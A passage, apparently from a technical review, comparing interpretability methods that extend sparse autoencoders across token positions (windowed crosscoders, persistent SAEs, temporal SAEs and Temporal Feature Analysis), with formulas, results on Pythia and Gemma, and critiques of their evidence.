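The most serious obstacle is that the language model is causal. An activation for "New York City" that starts at "New" depends on "York" and "City", which the model cannot use when it computes the vector at "New". If the reconstruction were inserted into the model, the vector at "New" could reveal that "York" comes next, which would make the prediction loss misleadingly low.

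An encoder that reads only up to the current token avoids this leak. But at "New" it can't determine whether "York" or "Orleans" will follow, and when it reaches "City", only one of the three vectors is left to reconstruct. The causal mask also makes the vector at "New" identical before "York" and before "Orleans", so the atoms for both phrases would duplicate the same first column. These problems matter less for analysing a finished text than for editing a running model.

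### Crosscoders over a window of positions

Crosscoders, which Anthropic (2024) introduced in a preliminary research note, usually join several layers. As *fmxcoders* (2026) describes the standard design, every layer has its own encoder and decoder, but all layers share one sparse code per token. The inputs could also come from different context positions, as *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) points out, though the crosscoder in that paper joins two models at the same token. For a window of $L$ positions starting at $t$, the formulas would be

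$$f = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\tau=0}^{L-1} W_{\text{enc}}^{(\tau)} x_{t+\tau} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_{t+\tau} = W_{\text{dec}}^{(\tau)} f + b_{\text{dec}}^{(\tau)}$$

The $j$-th columns of the $L$ decoders form a block like $D_j$ above, and the number of weights is the same as in the convolutional model. CSC adds up copies of atoms that start at different tokens to form one reconstruction of the text, whereas a crosscoder reconstructs each window separately. If the windows don't overlap, a phrase that starts one token later in its window needs a different atom, as happens when a sound recording is cut into windows. If the window moves one token at a time, the crosscoder reconstructs most tokens $L$ times.

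*Crosscoding Through Time: Sparse Feature Discovery Across Sequence Positions* compares such models, called temporal crosscoders, with ordinary SAEs and other temporal methods on a new set of tests called TempBench. (An earlier paper with the same main title, from 2025, applies crosscoders across training checkpoints instead of positions.) Temporal crosscoders did best in both synthetic settings and in two of the four real ones, more than any other method. They also detected backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and returns to an earlier step, at a 40% higher rate than ordinary SAEs, and were 15% more effective at inducing it.

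Backtracking is a favourable case for a window because it is a change over several tokens and detecting it afterwards does not require causal order. The 40% is also relative to conventional SAEs, not the other temporal methods.

### Atoms that fade over later tokens

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* avoids the leak by letting an activation affect only its own token and later ones. A standard encoder computes a sparse activation $a_j^{(t)}$ from the current vector. Each feature then keeps a state

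$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j\, h_j^{(t-1)} + (1-\lambda_j)\, a_j^{(t)}$$

and the decoder reconstructs the vector from the states. The coefficient $\lambda_j$, between 0 and 0.999, is learned for each feature. Substituting the formula into itself, with a state of zero before the text begins, gives

$$h_j^{(t)} = (1-\lambda_j)\sum_{\tau=0}^{t} \lambda_j^{\tau}\, a_j^{(t-\tau)}$$

This decoder is a convolution whose atoms are as long as the text. Column $\tau$ of atom $j$ is $(1-\lambda_j)\lambda_j^{\tau}d_j$, so all columns of an atom have the same direction, and their strength fades as $\tau$ grows. With $\lambda_j = 0.9$, a single activation of 10 contributes 1 at its own token, 0.9 at the next and 0.81 at the one after that. The method adds only one weight per feature.

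The researchers trained these SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 features and an average of 20 new activations per token. After training, most features faded quickly, and the 1% that faded most slowly tracked broad subjects. For probes that identified the subject of a passage, choosing features by their $\lambda_j$ worked nearly as well as choosing them using subject labels.

However, reconstruction did not improve. The persistent SAE explained 73% of the variance in Gemma, the same as BatchTopK, and 93% in Pythia, where BatchTopK explained 94%. This was despite its decoder having far more non-zero inputs, with 400 to 500 non-zero states at a typical token. One possible reason is that the encoder does not account for what the states already contain. Matching pursuit subtracts each copy before searching for the next, but this encoder can activate a feature again while its earlier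 activation is still contributing.

### Training neighbouring tokens to agree

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2025) keeps the kernel length at 1 and changes only the training loss. It reserves 20% of the features for high-level information, such as the topic, which should stay similar from one token to the next. The other 80% can represent details such as parts of speech.

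The loss has three terms. Let $\hat{x}_t^{H}$ be the reconstruction from the high-level features alone, $\hat{x}_t$ the reconstruction from all features, and $z_t$ the vector of high-level activations. For $N$ pairs of neighbouring tokens,

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\lVert x_t^{(i)} - \hat{x}_t^{H,(i)}\rVert_2^2 + \lVert x_t^{(i)} - \hat{x}_t^{(i)}\rVert_2^2\Big) + \alpha\,C$$

The last term, $C$, compares each token's high-level code with those of its neighbour and of the other pairs:

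$$C = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s(z_t^{(i)},\,z_{t-1}^{(i)})}}{\sum_k e^{s(z_t^{(i)},\,z_{t-1}^{(k)})}} + \log\frac{e^{s(z_t^{(i)},\,z_{t-1}^{(i)})}}{\sum_k e^{s(z_t^{(k)},\,z_{t-1}^{(i)})}}\right]$$

where $s$ is cosine similarity and $\alpha = 1$. This contrastive term is low when a token's high-level code resembles its own neighbour's more than those of the other pairs. Making the features constant does not achieve this. With two pairs, identical codes everywhere give a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ in each direction. If neighbours match perfectly and the two pairs share no features, the loss is 0.31.

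Bhalla and colleagues tested the method on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 features and a BatchTopK budget of 20. They compared it with BatchTopK SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs, in which a small part of the dictionary must also reconstruct the vector by itself. In the table, "change" is a feature's largest jump between neighbouring tokens relative to the change in the model's vector, averaged over active features, so lower values mean smoother features.

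| Model and method | Variance explained | Change, all features | Change, high-level part | Change, low-level part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-160M** | | | | |
| Temporal SAE | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.95 | 0.13 | – | – |
| **Gemma 2 2B** | | | | |
| Temporal SAE | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
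| BatchTopK SAE | 0.76 | 0.13 | – | – |

The features as a whole are hardly smoother than before. The new loss mainly sorts smooth features into one part of the dictionary and fast-changing ones into the other. This sorting still helps probes limited to a few features. On exam questions, such probes identified which subject and which question a token came from much better than probes using the other SAEs, with little or no loss in identifying parts of speech. Steering the model with high-level features also gave a better balance between changing the topic and keeping the text coherent, across 30 features graded by a language model.

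The choice of training pairs affects what the features represent. Pairing each token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbour raised accuracy on the particular question by 0.11 and lowered accuracy on parts of speech by 0.10. Replacing the contrastive term with a simple penalty on the squared difference between neighbouring codes lowered accuracy on subjects by 0.07.

The separation between high-level and low-level features may not be reliable. In a new training run of this method in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, the high-level features were smoother than the low-level ones in Gemma (0.10 against 0.15) but less smooth in Pythia (0.18 against 0.11). The two groups also didn't clearly differ in how long their features persisted.

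*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) averages the vectors in a chunk of text, encodes the average and trains the code to predict the average of a neighbouring chunk. This training favours the topic the chunks share over the wording of either one, but averaging discards word order. If the chunks have a fixed length, adding one token at the front changes which tokens fall in each chunk, so the codes don't simply shift along with the text.

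### Predicting each vector from earlier ones

Temporal Feature Analysis, the method that *Priors in Time* proposes, aims to spend the sparsity budget only on what is new at each token. It has four steps:

1. Encode the current vector and all earlier vectors densely with one shared dictionary $D$.
2. Use an attention layer, with the current token as the query, to combine the earlier codes into a predicted code $z_{p,t}$.
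3. Subtract $Dz_{p,t}$ from $x_t$ and encode the remainder with TopK or BatchTopK, which gives the sparse new code $z_{n,t}$.
4. Reconstruct the vector as $D(z_{p,t} + z_{n,t})$ plus a bias.

For example, if the previous vector was (4, 0) and the current one is (4, 1), the prediction can supply (4, 0). The sparse code then needs a feature only for (0, 1), and a topic that lasts for 200 tokens no longer has to use part of the budget at every token. The current vector helps choose which earlier codes to combine, so the prediction does not depend only on earlier tokens.

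The researchers trained it on a billion activations from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The table gives the normalised reconstruction error.

| Text | TopK SAE | BatchTopK SAE | Prediction only | Temporal Feature Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.155 | 0.152 | 0.34 | 0.139 |
| Web pages | 0.144 | 0.139 | 0.36 | 0.139 |
| Code | 0.154 | 0.149 | 0.38 | 0.152 |

Ordinary BatchTopK SAEs do as well on web pages and slightly better on code. They also explain the same share of the variance, to within one percentage point, on all three kinds of text. This is a weak result for a method that adds a dense code to the sparse one. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* gives the attention layer's size as about 1.07 billion parameters for a dictionary of 16,384 features on Gemma, while the dictionary has 37.7 million.

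The predicted part makes up 74 to 81% of the reconstruction's length but explains only 11 to 17% of the variance by itself. A nearly constant component would fit this pattern, and an ordinary SAE can supply a constant through its bias.

The evidence for the method is therefore the structure of its codes. In stories, the predicted codes were similar within an event and different between events, while ordinary SAE features mostly grouped tokens by word. In sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb, the predicted codes linked the words according to the correct reading. On a scale where 1 means identical structure, the predicted codes had a similarity of 0.75 to the slowly changing part of the activations, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for ordinary SAEs. For the fast-changing part, ordinary SAEs scored higher, at 0.54 against 0.18.

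Some of this smoothness comes from the design, since a weighted average over many earlier tokens changes slowly almost regardless of the features in it. Smoothing an ordinary SAE's codes across tokens would be a useful control. The results of an experiment with random walks on a small graph of words are harder to explain by averaging alone. After reading a long walk, Gemma predicts words that are neighbours on the graph. Editing its activations through the predicted codes changed these predictions as intended for four of nine words, and no other code had this effect.

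Training was also less reliable on Llama, where the sparse part often dominated and made the prediction useless until the researchers switched from TopK to BatchTopK. In a deep Llama layer, the predicted part never became dominant. The researchers suggest that ordinary SAEs may suit such layers, because layers near the output may discard context that is no longer needed.

### Linked tokens but identical positions

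All these methods at least partly relax the assumption that tokens are independent, though *Priors in Time* still assumes independence for the new code. They all keep the assumption that positions are alike, because no weight depends on the absolute position $t$.

| Method | Vectors the encoder reads | Vectors one activation helps to reconstruct | Weights vary with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary or temporal SAE | Current | Current | Nothing |
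| Convolution or crosscoder | All in the window | All in the window | Place in the window |
| Persistent SAE | Current | Current and later | Time since the activation |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | Current and earlier | Current | Nothing |

Linking tokens can even encourage features that track position. The contrastive loss matches neighbouring tokens, which have almost the same position, while the other pairs in the batch usually combine tokens from different positions in their texts. A positional feature therefore helps identify the matching pair, as a topic feature does. In chat conversations, the predicted codes of Temporal Feature Analysis arranged tokens smoothly from early to late, although growing context could also cause this. Models with learned absolute position embeddings would provide a stronger test, but the main experiments with these two methods use Pythia and Gemma, which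 have RoPE.

The start of a text is still a special case. In a persistent SAE, a feature with $\lambda_j = 0.99$ and a constant activation reaches only 10% of its full contribution after ten tokens and 63% after a hundred. In Temporal Feature Analysis, position 0 has no earlier vectors to predict from, and position 1 has only the vector at position 0, which predicts an ordinary token poorly if it is a sink.

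Sinks can also spread their effect to later tokens. A persistent feature with $\lambda_j = 0.5$ that contributes 3,000 at a sink still contributes 1,500 at the next token, so only features that fade almost immediately can represent the sink without causing errors later. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* avoids the problem at the start of the text by removing the BOS position from the training data, as is done for many ordinary SAEs.

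Encoding several vectors together does not by itself make the features for sinks stable, since Delisle and Tan had to remove PC1 from both inputs of their crosscoders. Their two inputs came from the same token, for example at two layers or two training checkpoints. But a crosscoder over positions would probably need a similar correction whenever its window includes a sink.
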